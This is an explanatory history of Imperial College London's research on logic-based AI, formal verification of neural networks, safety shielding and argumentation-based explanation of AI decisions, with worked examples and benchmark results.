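# The History and Organisation of Safe and Verifiable AI Research at Imperial College London

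## Logic, agents and argument at Imperial before 2016

Imperial College London's Department of Computing has worked on artificial intelligence since the 1970s, for much of that time using formal logic. Three of its professors lead the work covered here. Alessio Lomuscio proves properties of AI systems, and Francesca Toni builds formal models of argument and uses them to explain decisions. Murray Shanahan used to study common-sense reasoning through logic and now writes about how to describe language models (networks that learn from text to predict and produce text).

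"Safe" is the loosest of the terms these researchers use. For Lomuscio's group, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab, it means fit to deploy, and the group's work ranges from finding weaknesses in systems to monitoring those already in use. "Verifiable" is narrower. A system is verifiable if someone can prove mathematically that it has a stated property in every case the proof covers. The specification states that property exactly, and formal verification is the process of proving it. A system is "explainable" if people can see why it gave a particular output. A system can be verifiable without being explainable. For example, an engineer might prove that a controller never opens two valves at once without knowing why it opened a particular valve.

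A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. Suppose the valve controller reads 30 yes/no signals, which can combine in 2^30 ways, or about 1.07 billion. A tester who tries a million combinations has covered roughly 0.1% of them. But if the valves never move at the same moment, and the only instruction that opens each valve requires the other to be closed, we can prove that no combination of signals opens both without trying any. The proof applies only to a written description of the controller. If the description leaves out the possibility that a valve sticks, the plant can still flood even though the proof is correct.

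### A statute that runs as a program

Robert Kowalski, an American logician, brought logic to Imperial when he arrived from Edinburgh at the turn of 1975. Kowalski (1988) recalled in *The Early Years of Logic Programming* that nobody at the college had taken an interest in the subject before. He and Alain Colmerauer of Marseille had worked out logic programming in the early 1970s. It treats a sentence such as "A holds if B and C hold" both as a claim about the world and as a procedure for showing A by showing B and then C. The Marseille group's programming language, Prolog, runs such sentences directly.

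Funding for logic programming grew in the 1980s, when Britain launched a computing research programme in response to Japan's. By about 1985, Imperial's logic programming group had some 50 people on thirteen grants. Kowalski (2002), in *A Short Story of My Life and Work*, describes years of conflict with departmental colleagues who wanted the government to back mainstream software engineering and formal methods, which include verification. Logic-based AI and formal methods competed for the same funds for a while, though Lomuscio's work would later combine them.

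The group's best-known program came out of this period. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of a 1981 statute into rules that a computer could run. In simplified form, the first rule reads:

> X is a British citizen if
> X was born in the UK once the Act was in force, and
> at the time of X's birth, X had a parent who was a citizen or had settled in the UK.

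The sample question is whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, is a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program works backwards from that question and prompts the user only for facts that the rules cannot supply, such as where Peter was born. When it asks who Peter's father is, the user can type "why" to see the rule that needs the answer. When it answers yes, under section 1.1, the user can type "how" to see the rule with its conditions filled in: Peter is alive, he acquired citizenship at birth, the date in question is later than the birth, and nothing has ended the citizenship since. The user can type "how" again to see how the program established any of these conditions. These explanations needed no separate theory because they consist of the chain of rules that produced the answer.

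The program could not judge whether someone was "of good character", so it gave conditional answers, such as that a person was a citizen if they were of good character. Its makers tried it on few cases and never meant to finish it as a working system; COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022) classes it as a proof of concept. As Sergot and colleagues translated the Act, later sections kept forcing them to change rules they had already written. "Parent", for instance, turned out to need a date, because a child could become legitimate when its parents married. They admitted that, while one can rigorously derive theorems from axioms, there is no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms, a limit that applies to every later method in this history.

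In *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, Tiscornia (1995) counted the Imperial projects as the first and best known of their kind. In 2021 Stanford University gave its first CodeX Prize to three of the paper's authors, Sergot, Sadri and Kowalski. The prize citation, as quoted by Kowalski, describes the paper as one of the most widely cited in computational law.

One short clause of the Act was especially hard to turn into a program. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. The program therefore has to draw this conclusion when information is missing, and withdraw it if the parents are found and do not qualify. Classical logic cannot do this, because adding a fact to a classical theory never removes a conclusion. Logicians call reasoning that can withdraw conclusions non-monotonic, and much of the research at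 Imperial over the next decade was about how to do it correctly.

### The event calculus

Time raises the same difficulty. If someone switches on a light at time 1, anyone would say it is still on at time 3. A program that reasons strictly from the information it is given can't conclude this if it has been told what switching does but not what stays the same as time passes. One could add a sentence for every event and every fact it does not affect, but 50 kinds of event and 100 facts would need about 5,000 such sentences. The frame problem is to find a compact and correct substitute for them.

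Kowalski and Marek Sergot, the first author of the Nationality Act paper, published an answer in 1986 under the name event calculus. Events initiate facts and terminate them, and a single rule does the rest:

> fact F holds at time T2 if
> some event at an earlier time T1 initiated F, and
> no event from T1 up to T2 terminated F.

For the light, F is "the light is on", T1 is 1 and T2 is 3. The program finds the switching-on, searches for an event that would end the fact, finds none, and concludes that the light is on. Adding "someone switches it off at time 2" removes that conclusion. The word "no" in the last line means "none that the program can find", which is sound only if the record of events is complete. If the record omits the switching-off, the program wrongly concludes that the light is still on.

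A puzzle from Yale had shown that compactness was only part of the problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. A natural way to formalise persistence is to prefer the story with the fewest changes, but two stories tie. In one, Fred dies. In the other, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. The event calculus rules out the second story because waiting is not an event that terminates "the gun is loaded".

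Shanahan took this work furthest, in the 1997 book *Solving the Frame Problem*. Shanahan's *Biography* lists a computing degree from Imperial in 1984, research posts in the department from 1987 to 1995, and then three years at Queen Mary and Westfield College, during which the book appeared. Shanahan then returned to Imperial, first in electrical engineering and later in Computing, as reader in 2005 and professor in 2006. Around 2000, Shanahan had left symbolic AI to study the brain. Kowalski later judged that the event calculus reasons correctly about change but too slowly for most practical uses.

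### Assumption-based argumentation

By 1990 there were half a dozen competing logics for reasoning by default, each with its own notation and its own account of which conclusions follow. Toni, then Kowalski's doctoral student on a project funded by the Japanese company Fujitsu, worked on what these logics had in common. Phan Minh Dung of the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok, who visited Imperial repeatedly, worked on the same question. Toni completed the PhD in 1995. *An abstract, argumentation-theoretic approach to default reasoning* (Bondarenko, Dung, Kowalski and Toni, 1997) gives the fullest statement of the result.

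Their framework needs a set of inference rules, a theory (the sentences one accepts outright), a set of assumptions, and for each assumption a contrary, meaning the sentence that would defeat it. A set of assumptions *attacks* an assumption if, together with the theory, it implies that assumption's contrary. Take a vehicle that must decide whether the road ahead is empty:

- The road is empty if the sensor detects nothing and the sensor works.
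- The sensor is unreliable if there is a report of fog and the report is current.

The theory also contains two facts, that the sensor detects nothing and that there is a report of fog. It has two assumptions, "the sensor works", whose contrary is "the sensor is unreliable", and "the report is current", whose contrary is "the report is out of date".

Without the fog report, nothing attacks "the sensor works", and the vehicle may conclude that the road is empty. With the report, the assumption that the report is current implies that the sensor is unreliable, so it attacks "the sensor works". Nothing attacks that assumption in turn, so the vehicle can no longer conclude that the road is empty. If a newer report of clear air arrives, and there is a rule that a newer report puts the old one out of date, this defeats the assumption that the fog report is current, and the vehicle may again conclude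 that the road is empty.

Bondarenko and colleagues call a set of assumptions admissible if it does not attack itself and it attacks every set that attacks it. Most older logics were stricter, requiring an acceptable set to attack every assumption outside it. They thought this requirement "unnecessarily opinionated", since it forces one to take a position on matters irrelevant to the question. It can also leave no acceptable set. Their example is the perverse rule that a person is innocent if not proved innocent. The assumption "not proved innocent" attacks itself, so no acceptable set can contain it. But nothing else attacks it, so under the stricter requirement no acceptable set can leave it out either. The empty set of assumptions is still admissible.

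Admissible sets can support conflicting conclusions. If a person is innocent unless proved guilty, and also guilty unless proved innocent, one admissible set supports innocence and another supports guilt. A credulous reasoner may accept either verdict, while a sceptical one accepts only what every acceptable set supports, and so reaches no verdict here. The formalism allows both policies, but the choice between them matters greatly for a vehicle on a foggy road.

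Kowalski and Toni (1996) connected this work back to law in *Abstract Argumentation*, which treated legal reasoning as a contest over which of two conflicting rules to apply. Like the "how" command, the method leaves a readable record, in this case of which reasons met which objections. Toni, who now leads the department's Computational Logic and Argumentation group, has used such records since 2017 to explain the outputs of other AI systems.

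### Model checking and what agents know

Lomuscio came to the same department from a different background, with a 1999 doctorate on the formal logic of knowledge. In *Team*, Lomuscio names Sergot as a postdoctoral supervisor. AcademicJobs' *Alessio Lomuscio* dates the move to Imperial to 2006, after posts at King's College London and University College London.

The subject was multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots act on their own information and affect one another. Logicians had long had axioms for knowledge, and one could in principle verify a system by deriving its specification from them. Few people did, partly because such derivations take so much computation, as Lomuscio and Penczek explain in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (2007). In model checking, the engineer instead describes the system as a set of states and moves between them, and a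 program examines every state that the system can reach. Lomuscio and Raimondi presented a tool of this kind in *MCMAS* (2006), while still at University College London, and it became the main product of Lomuscio's early years at Imperial.

An agent's local state is all the information it holds. Here, an agent "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state of the whole system in which that agent's local state is the same as it is now. This definition does not involve belief or understanding.

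The standard example, which Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, work through in full, has a sender and a receiver on a line that may lose messages but never garbles them. The sender holds one bit, 0 or 1, and sends it over and over until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver stays silent until it gets the bit, and from then on sends acknowledgements. Leaving aside the state of the line, the two agents' local states could combine in twelve ways, but only six can occur. Here are the three in which the bit is 0:

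| Sender's local state | Receiver's local state | Receiver knows the bit? | Sender knows that it does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bit 0, no acknowledgement | nothing received | no | no |
| bit 0, no acknowledgement | received 0 | yes | no |
| bit 0, acknowledgement in | received 0 | yes | yes |

The sender's local state is the same in the first two rows, but the receiver has nothing in one of them, so the sender cannot tell whether the receiver has the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The specification "whenever the sender has an acknowledgement, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit" is therefore true in every reachable state.

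A stronger specification, which requires common knowledge of the bit, fails. Common knowledge means that both agents know the bit, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In the third row, the receiver cannot rule out the second, because no one confirms that the acknowledgement arrived. In the second row, the sender cannot rule out the first. In the first row, the receiver has heard nothing and cannot rule out that the bit is 1. Three steps, each to a state that one of the agents cannot rule out, therefore lead from the third row to a state where the bit is not 0, so the agents lack common knowledge that it is 0.

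Faults can also be added to the model, so a designer can learn their effects before building the system. Lomuscio and Raimondi found that the first specification still held when the receiver sometimes failed to send an acknowledgement. It failed when the receiver could acknowledge a bit it had never received.

A reader can keep track of six states, but each added yes/no variable doubles the number, so 30 variables give about a billion states and 40 give about a trillion. MCMAS avoids listing them by working on formulas that describe whole sets of states. With 30 variables, for example, the formula "x1" describes the roughly half a billion states in which the first variable is true. The tool stores such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees with the repeated parts merged, and computes with the diagrams directly.

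The 2006 test case was a puzzle about cryptographers at dinner who want to find out whether one of them paid the bill without learning which one. With three diners, the check took 0.37 seconds. With eight, the model had 121 variables and about 10^36 states, too many to search one by one. The check still finished, but it took eight hours, compared with under three minutes for seven diners. Running time does not depend only on the number of variables. In the tests that Lomuscio and colleagues ran for the 2015 version, a puzzle about 100 muddy children (515 variables) took between six and thirteen minutes, depending on the order in which the diagrams listed the variables. One about 25 prisoners, with only 196 variables, took more than an hour and a half at best. The encoding works when the system has regularities to exploit, and puzzles tend to have more of them than engineered systems do. MCMAS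 also had real applications, including security protocols, where it confirmed known bugs in some and proved others correct.

### Systems without written rules

All of this work assumed that somebody had described the system in explicit rules. The Nationality Act was already written as rules. The event calculus needs a list of what each event starts and stops, argumentation needs a specification of what counts against what, and MCMAS needs a protocol for every agent.

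A neural network, by contrast, is a program made of layers of simple numerical units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them from data. Every strength can be inspected, but none is a statement about fog or sensors, so a user who types "how" can get back only arithmetic. There are also far more possibilities to consider. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take about 10^1888 forms, compared with the 10^36 states of the eight cryptographers. In the mid-2010s, Lomuscio's group began to look for other ways of proving things about such networks. A proof needs a specification, though, and nobody can write down the exact conditions under which an image shows a pedestrian, which is usually why people train a network for the job.

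## Proving properties of neural networks, and the company Safe Intelligence, from 2016

Lomuscio's group got around the missing specification by proving narrower properties. If a network correctly finds a pedestrian in a photograph, an engineer can require it to keep finding one when each pixel gets slightly lighter or darker. Researchers call this property robustness, meaning that the output stays acceptable when the input changes within a stated range. For a controller, the engineer can instead specify a wrong output and check whether any permitted input produces it.

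A network with two inputs is enough to show how the proofs work. Let x1 and x2 each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the output be

> ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The group's methods deal mostly with networks built from ReLU units. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 2.5. Testing cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

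The quickest method follows the range of each number through the network. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each unit gives at most 2 and the output is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property. It is loose because the first unit reaches 2 only when x2 is 1 and the second only when x2 is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once.

A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it, such as (z + 2)/2 for z between −2 and 2. Adding the lines for the two units gives x1 + 2, because x2 cancels out, so the output is at most 3, which is still not enough.

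The exact method works case by case. Each unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. The output is 2·x1 when both units are on, x1 + x2 when only the first is on, x1 − x2 when only the second is on, and 0 when both are off. None of these can exceed 2, which proves the property. But the number of cases doubles with each unit, so 300 units would make about 10^90. Most of the group's work since 2017 has gone into reaching the exact answer without checking every case.

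### Networks as constraints

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, turned the cases into constraints that a commercial solver could handle. They gave every unit a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. Here are the constraints, in the form that the group used by 2020, for a unit with output y whose input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive:

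> y ≥ 0
> y ≥ z
> y ≤ u·δ
> y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

These constraints force y to equal z when δ is 1, meaning the unit is on, and to be 0 when δ is 0. A set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer linear program. To prove the property, the engineer adds the constraint "the output is above 2.5" and uses a solver to look for values that satisfy all the constraints. If there are none, the property holds. Otherwise, the values include an input that violates the property, which the engineer can check by running it through the network.

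The solver first lets δ be any number between 0 and 1. In the example, where l is −2 and u is 2, y can then be as high as (z + 2)/2, which is the straight line from before, so the first bound is again 3. The solver then fixes one δ after another until it has ruled out every case. How long this takes depends heavily on l and u. The 2017 version used a single "sufficiently large" constant instead of l and u, and with a constant of 100 the first bound would have been 101.

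Guy Katz and colleagues had independently published another exact method, Reluplex, a few months earlier. Lomuscio and Maganti tried their own method on a controller with three layers of 16 units, which they had trained to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Three of the four properties they checked held. For example, when the pole leaned 4 to 5 degrees to the right and the cart was near the middle of its track, the controller always strongly favoured pushing right. The fourth failed, because the solver found a state near the left end of the track in which the controller pushed the wrong way. This took the solver less than a second.

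Bigger problems took longer to solve, but size was not the only factor. Questions about a 232-unit network that swings up a jointed arm took from half a second to 47 seconds to answer. A text classifier with 512 units took 40 seconds, but only after Lomuscio and Maganti had fixed 950 of its 1,000 inputs.

### Agents that act on their surroundings

A controller's mistakes matter because of their later effects, so Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, added the controller's environment to the constraints. One of their examples is a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track 10 metres long. Given the cart's position p and speed u, a network chooses a force a, between −1 and 1 newtons, to apply for one second. Away from the ends of the track, the new position is p + u + a/2 and the new speed is u + a. Both formulas are linear, so the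 solver can handle them together with the network, and repeating the constraints for each second lets it check what the cart could do over several seconds. A pendulum's motion is not linear, so they approximated it with linear pieces, and the result also depends on that approximation.

This works for a fixed number of steps. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that when the surroundings can respond in more than one way, no algorithm can always decide whether such a system will ever reach a bad state. They therefore checked only a limited number of steps, which can still find bugs that appear early.

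### Venus and VeriNet

The 2018 program, NSVerify, only gave the solver the constraints. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) presented Venus, a tool that helps the solver by using the structure of the network. Suppose the example had a further layer, with a unit whose input is ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). That input could range from −2 to 2. But if the second unit is off, the subtracted term is 0, so the input to the new unit cannot be negative. Venus looks for such dependencies while the solver is running and adds them as constraints. Each dependency rules out a quarter of the on/off combinations.

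Venus also splits the inputs. Cutting the ranges of x1 and x2 at 0 gives four squares. In the square where both are positive, the first unit is always on and the input to the second lies between −1 and 1, so a closer-fitting line brings the bound down to 2.5. The bound is also 2.5 when x1 is positive and x2 negative, and it is 1 in the other two squares. These bounds prove the property without any case analysis. But cutting every pixel range of a 28 by 28 image once would make 2^784 pieces, so Venus estimates whether another cut is worthwhile and passes the problem to the solver if it is not.

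Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with NSVerify and two leading tools from elsewhere, allowing an hour per question. Some questions were about whether small changes to a picture could change a network's answer. The others were about networks designed to advise unmanned aircraft on steering to avoid collisions.

| Networks tested (2020) | Questions | Venus solved | Neurify solved | Marabou solved | NSVerify solved |
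|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1,024 hidden units | 100 | 100 | 65 | 0 | 95 |
| Small colour photographs, 2,048 hidden units | 100 | 100 | 76 | 0 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 45 networks | 172 | 170 | 167 | 156 | 6 |

On the digits, the basic constraints alone took 13,555 seconds and left two problems unsolved, while the full tool solved them all in 5,953 seconds. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have few inputs, splitting the inputs accounted for most of the improvement. Botoeva and colleagues had switched off the dependency analysis for that test.

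VeriNet, the group's other tool, improves the straight-line method. It grew out of a master's thesis that Lomuscio supervised (Henriksen, 2019), and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) describes the finished version. VeriNet carries the lines through the network layer by layer, so the solver only has to deal with the inputs and outputs. In the example it would get the bound of 3, and the solver might return x1 = 1, x2 = 0 as an input that breaks the property. VeriNet checks such inputs by running them through the real network. Here the output is 2, so the input does not break the property. VeriNet then searches for a real violation by adjusting the input in whichever direction makes one more likely.

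If that fails, VeriNet splits the unit that contributes most to the looseness of the bound. Suppose this is the first unit. With it off, the bound is 2, and that half is finished. With it on, the bound is still 3, so VeriNet also splits the second unit and gets a bound of 2 in both cases. VeriNet has checked three cases instead of four, and the saving can be enormous in large networks.

On fully connected digit-recognition networks of up to 1,024 units, VeriNet found every violation in under a second, while Neurify failed to finish on several within an hour. The largest network VeriNet was tested on had 56,384 units and was trained on small colour photographs. Henriksen and Lomuscio knew of no larger network that anyone had verified with a complete method, one that can in principle always reach a definite answer. When each pixel value could change by 0.05, VeriNet proved the network robust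 on 49 of 50 photographs and found a violation on the other. When each could change by 0.5, it proved robustness for none, found 13 violations and left 37 undecided. The changes the researchers tested on other networks suggest that pixel values ran from 0 to 255, in which case 0.5 is half the difference between one shade and the next.

The US defence research agency DARPA helped pay for both tools through its Assured Autonomy programme. Lomuscio's Chair in Emerging Technologies, from the Royal Academy of Engineering, also supported the work.

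Imperial entered both tools in the 2021 international competition for neural network verification, against ten others. The competition awarded ten points for a correct proof and deducted 100 for a wrong answer (Bak, Liu and Johnson, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, 2021). The networks and specifications grew larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023).

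None of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition came from Imperial. The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team based at the University of Illinois. It combines straight-line bounds with case splitting, uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks, and runs on graphics processors. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification "an open problem".

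One difficulty they describe is that the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an input at the edge of a property can break it on one machine and satisfy it on another. In 2020 Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledged that VeriNet's guarantees did not allow for rounding, though they knew of no case in which it had mattered. By 2026 the organisers had to rewrite their rules for borderline cases.

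### How far the guarantees reach

Lomuscio once hoped for much more than this. He said in Silverman's article for Imperial, *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*, that mathematical proofs would give "complete confidence that safety critical systems will perform correctly in all scenarios". He was speaking soon after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle.

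The methods above do not come close to that. The proof about the two-input network covers only inputs between −1 and 1. If x1 is 2 and x2 is 0, the output is 4. Similarly, a proof that a network is robust on 49 photographs does not cover any other photograph. In the Uber case, Lomuscio noted that the car's sensors had detected the woman several seconds before the crash, so a proof that the car could reliably detect pedestrians might have been correct and still not have saved her. To rule out the crash, someone would have had to specify how the whole car should behave around a person crossing the road. Specifying how a chatbot should behave is harder still, because there is no agreed and exact definition of behaving well.

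The other obstacle is the size of the networks. Botoeva and colleagues wrote in 2020 that verification could not yet handle the networks industry used, and that this was unlikely to change soon.

Lomuscio now makes the narrower claim that the guarantees hold in the neighbourhood of selected inputs, according to the summary of a February 2025 talk published by I-X, Imperial's AI initiative. He argues that this is still much more than testing can offer, since one proof can cover infinitely many changes in lighting around an image. He also points out that engineers can use the same methods during training to make networks more robust. His group has worked with Boeing on networks that detect runways and estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline.

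This seems a good reply, but it leaves open how to choose the inputs and how many neighbourhoods would be enough to certify an aircraft.

The lab's research now extends beyond image classifiers. Lomuscio lists vision transformers (a newer design of image network), models that handle both images and text, and models that control robots. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab also lists conversational assistants and agents that run business workflows.

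### Shielding

Another approach is to check a network's actions while it runs, rather than prove its properties beforehand. Francesco Belardinelli, who leads a separate group at Imperial, works on this for agents that learn by trial and error. His method, called shielding, uses a second program to replace any action that could lead to a breach of a safety rule with a safe one.

In another version of the cart example, the cart must never pass the 10-metre mark. It is at 6 metres, moving at 2 metres per second. If the network outputs a full push forwards, a second later the cart will be at 8.5 metres, moving at 3 metres per second. Even with full braking it would need another 4.5 metres to stop, so the shield blocks the push. If the network outputs no force, the cart will be at 8 metres, still moving at 2 metres per second, and can stop at exactly 10. A cautious shield might brake anyway, but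 a permissive one lets the cart coast, because it intervenes only when necessary.

The proof is about the shield and the cart, so the network can be any size. But it relies on the formulas for the cart's motion, and the cart can still overshoot if its brakes are weaker than the formulas assume. Belardinelli's group, FMAI, lists guarantees of permissive safety among its aims, both for single agents and for several acting together. In January 2026 it presented two papers at the AAAI conference in Singapore. One improved agents' learning by training a separate policy to collect their experience, so that the results vary less. This improves performance more than safety.

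### Safe Intelligence

Lomuscio founded Safe Intelligence in 2021 to sell verification to companies, and is its chief technology officer. In February 2025, UKTN reported that the company had raised £4.15 million in a seed round led by Amadeus Capital Partners (*Imperial spinout building AI model testing system raises £4m*). Steven Willmott had recently joined as chief executive.

The company's platform checks a model against a range of changes at once. In *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, Silverman gives the example of an AI autopilot landing an aircraft at sunset. A tester would try the light of one sunset, while the platform covers all the changes in light a sunset could bring. The company says it can also make models more robust automatically.

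Silverman names two uses: models that financial firms could use for lending decisions, and systems that the aviation industry is developing to control autonomous cargo aircraft. The lending models look easier to verify. They may have a few dozen inputs, whereas an image has thousands, and some of their specifications are easy to write down. For example, a lender might require that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal when everything else stays the same.

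The more detailed public evidence comes from aviation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Safe Intelligence and the aircraft company Joby Aviation, proves robustness to camera movements. This is harder than proving robustness to a change in brightness, because each pixel changes in a complicated way as the camera turns. In the paper's example of a stop sign, turning the camera through 10 degrees changes one pixel from black to white and then to grey.

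They calculate the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fit straight lines above and below. The true value might cross those lines between samples, so they work out the fastest it can change. If it can change by at most 0.1 per degree, and two samples one degree apart have the same value, it can rise by no more than 0.05 between them. They then move the lines outwards by the largest possible error, so that the true value always lies between them, and an adapted version of Venus carries these bounds through the network.

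The method was up to 89% faster than earlier work and gave bounds up to 7% tighter. It revealed systematic weaknesses in some of the competition's standard networks and showed that camera movement could cause errors in a classifier meant to detect whether a runway is visible. It applies to scenes that are mostly flat, such as runways and road signs, with nothing blocking the view.

According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, Safe Intelligence also reports that it has validated image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, including vision transformers. The largest of these is far larger than any network in the 2020 papers, but the changes the company checks are rotation, scaling and shifting, which take only a few numbers to describe. The guarantee also holds only under specified conditions.

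In 2026 the company opened early access to Spec27, a product for AI applications and agents. Customers describe the behaviour they expect, and Spec27 generates tests and monitors the system through the same access that users have. It does not need the model's weights, but without them it cannot prove properties of the network as Venus and VeriNet do.

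## Explaining AI decisions and describing language models, from 2017

When a bank's model rejects someone's loan application, they want to know the reason and may want to dispute it. A proof that the model is robust does not explain the rejection. From about 2017, Toni's group used formal models of argument to explain decisions and let people dispute them, first in systems that recommend films and later with language models.

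### A recommender that users can correct

Toni built the film recommender with two doctoral students, Antonio Rago and Oana Cocarascu. Like commercial systems, it uses a film's features, such as its director and genre, and the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict whether someone will enjoy it. Unlike them, it treats each piece of evidence as an argument. In Silverman's example, a user likes the director of *Catch Me If You Can*, which supports recommending it, but she has given other dramas low ratings, which counts against it. The system weighs these arguments to produce a score.

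If she asks why the film came up, she can see which argument counted most. She can reply that she doesn't care about directors, which reduces every director's effect on the system's predictions. Or she can object to the other argument, perhaps because she likes dramas in general and happened to rate a few bad ones.

In the assumption-based argumentation of the 1990s, an attack either succeeded or failed. Taste is a matter of degree, so the recommender gives its arguments numerical strengths, and its arguments can support a conclusion as well as attack it. Its explanations are accurate because the arguments the user sees are the ones that produced the score.

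The group took a similar approach to medicine. Clinical guidelines usually cover one disease at a time, and the treatments for two diseases can interact badly. In the ROAD2H project, a doctor could tell the system that avoiding harm to a patient's heart mattered more than controlling their lung disease. The system would then recommend only lung treatments that were unlikely to affect the heart, and explain the recommendation.

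### Toni's grants and the Centre for Explainable AI

Two large grants paid for much of the later work. JP Morgan and the Royal Academy of Engineering funded a research chair for Toni from October 2020 to September 2025, according to Imperial College London's *Projects*. The Academy describes the chair's aim as two-way conversation, in which people question a machine's explanations and give feedback. The Academy expected the bank to use such systems against money laundering and to help customers invest.

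The second grant, €2.5 million from the European Research Council, ran from October 2021 to September 2026 and funded ADIX, short for "Argumentation-based Deep Interactive eXplanations". Brogan explains in *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible* that most research on explainable AI had produced "shallow" explanations, which give little idea of how an algorithm reaches its conclusions. ADIX was meant to produce deeper explanations and use people's feedback on them to improve the outputs.

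Toni is also the founding leader of Imperial's Centre for Explainable AI, which brings together researchers from computing, surgery, design engineering, transport and other fields. One of its projects studied how cancer risk algorithms affect doctors' judgement. Its seminar series began in 2019 and was still running in October 2026, but every project the centre lists has passed its end date.

Toni's newer grants are for more specific uses. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council awarded £1.61 million to NeSyDebates, which Toni leads with colleagues at Imperial and a Cambridge law professor. They plan to extract arguments from laws and policies and use them to detect and prevent violations by AI systems that process legal documents or generate images. The project was one of four chosen from 85 proposals, according to APSS Lab's *NeSyDebates*.

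The other grant is £800,000 over two years for AI agents that help chemists develop and manufacture drugs. The partners include Cambridge, King's College London and AstraZeneca (Ntumba, *Imperial researcher awarded Alchemy Frontier Funding to develop explainable AI*). The agents will learn by trial and error in a simulator at Cambridge and argue with people and one another.

### Language models that argue both sides

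A chatbot will readily give reasons for its answer, but they may not be what led it to that answer. This is also true of chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, took the final decision away from the model. ADIX, Toni's chair and the doctoral centre that Imperial runs with King's all helped to fund the work. To check a claim:

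1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it.
2. The model scores each argument between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is.
3. A fixed rule combines the scores, and the claim counts as true if the result is above 0.5.

Let c be the claim's starting score, s the strength of the supporting argument and a the strength of the attacking one. The rule is:

> if s is larger, the result is c + (1 − c)·(s − a)
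> if a is larger, the result is c − c·(a − s)
> if they are equal, the result is c

Suppose the claim starts with a score of 0.5, and has a supporting argument scored 0.8 and an attacking argument scored 0.4. The supporting argument is stronger by 0.4, so the claim's score moves four tenths of the way from 0.5 to 1. This takes it to 0.7, and the verdict is "true". A user who thinks the supporting argument is poor can cut its score to 0.2. The attacking argument is then stronger by 0.2, so the claim's score moves two tenths of the way from 0.5 to 0. This takes it to 0.4, and the verdict changes to "false".

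Arguments can have supporters and attackers of their own. If the user had instead added an objection of strength 0.5 to the original attacker, the attacker's strength would have dropped from 0.4 to 0.2 and the claim's would have risen to 0.8.

Freedman and colleagues proved that strengthening an argument on the claim's side can never lower the claim's score, though it does not always raise it. For example, if a claim already has a supporter with a strength of 1, adding a second supporter does not change the score.

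To test the method, they turned questions from three existing datasets into claims, and used 500 from each, half of them true. One set covered common misconceptions, another covered facts that take several steps to work out, and the third came from medical exams. They compared the method with asking the model directly, asking it for a confidence score, and chain-of-thought. They tried seven models on all three sets, and the larger GPT-4o on the medical claims only. Here is the accuracy of the two OpenAI models from 2024, with one argument on each side:

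| Model and claims | Direct question | Chain-of-thought | Confidence score only | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, claim starts at model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85% | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

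Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as chain-of-thought, while letting people see and contest how it reached a verdict. The last column of results supports this. But when the claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that the arguments alone decided the verdict, the method did 4 to 12 percentage points worse than asking the model directly. It matched direct questioning only when the claim started at the model's own estimate of whether it was true. Those estimates were almost as accurate on their own, and adding arguments improved accuracy by two points at most. So most of the method's accuracy seems to come from an estimate that the model doesn't explain.

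### Can users catch a bad score?

The scores for the arguments could be wrong too. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared the original approach, asking the model for a score, with three more complex ones that measure how much ten of the model's responses agree. Asking directly was the most accurate in 25 of 36 set-ups and not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. The study used fairly small models and ran each experiment only once.

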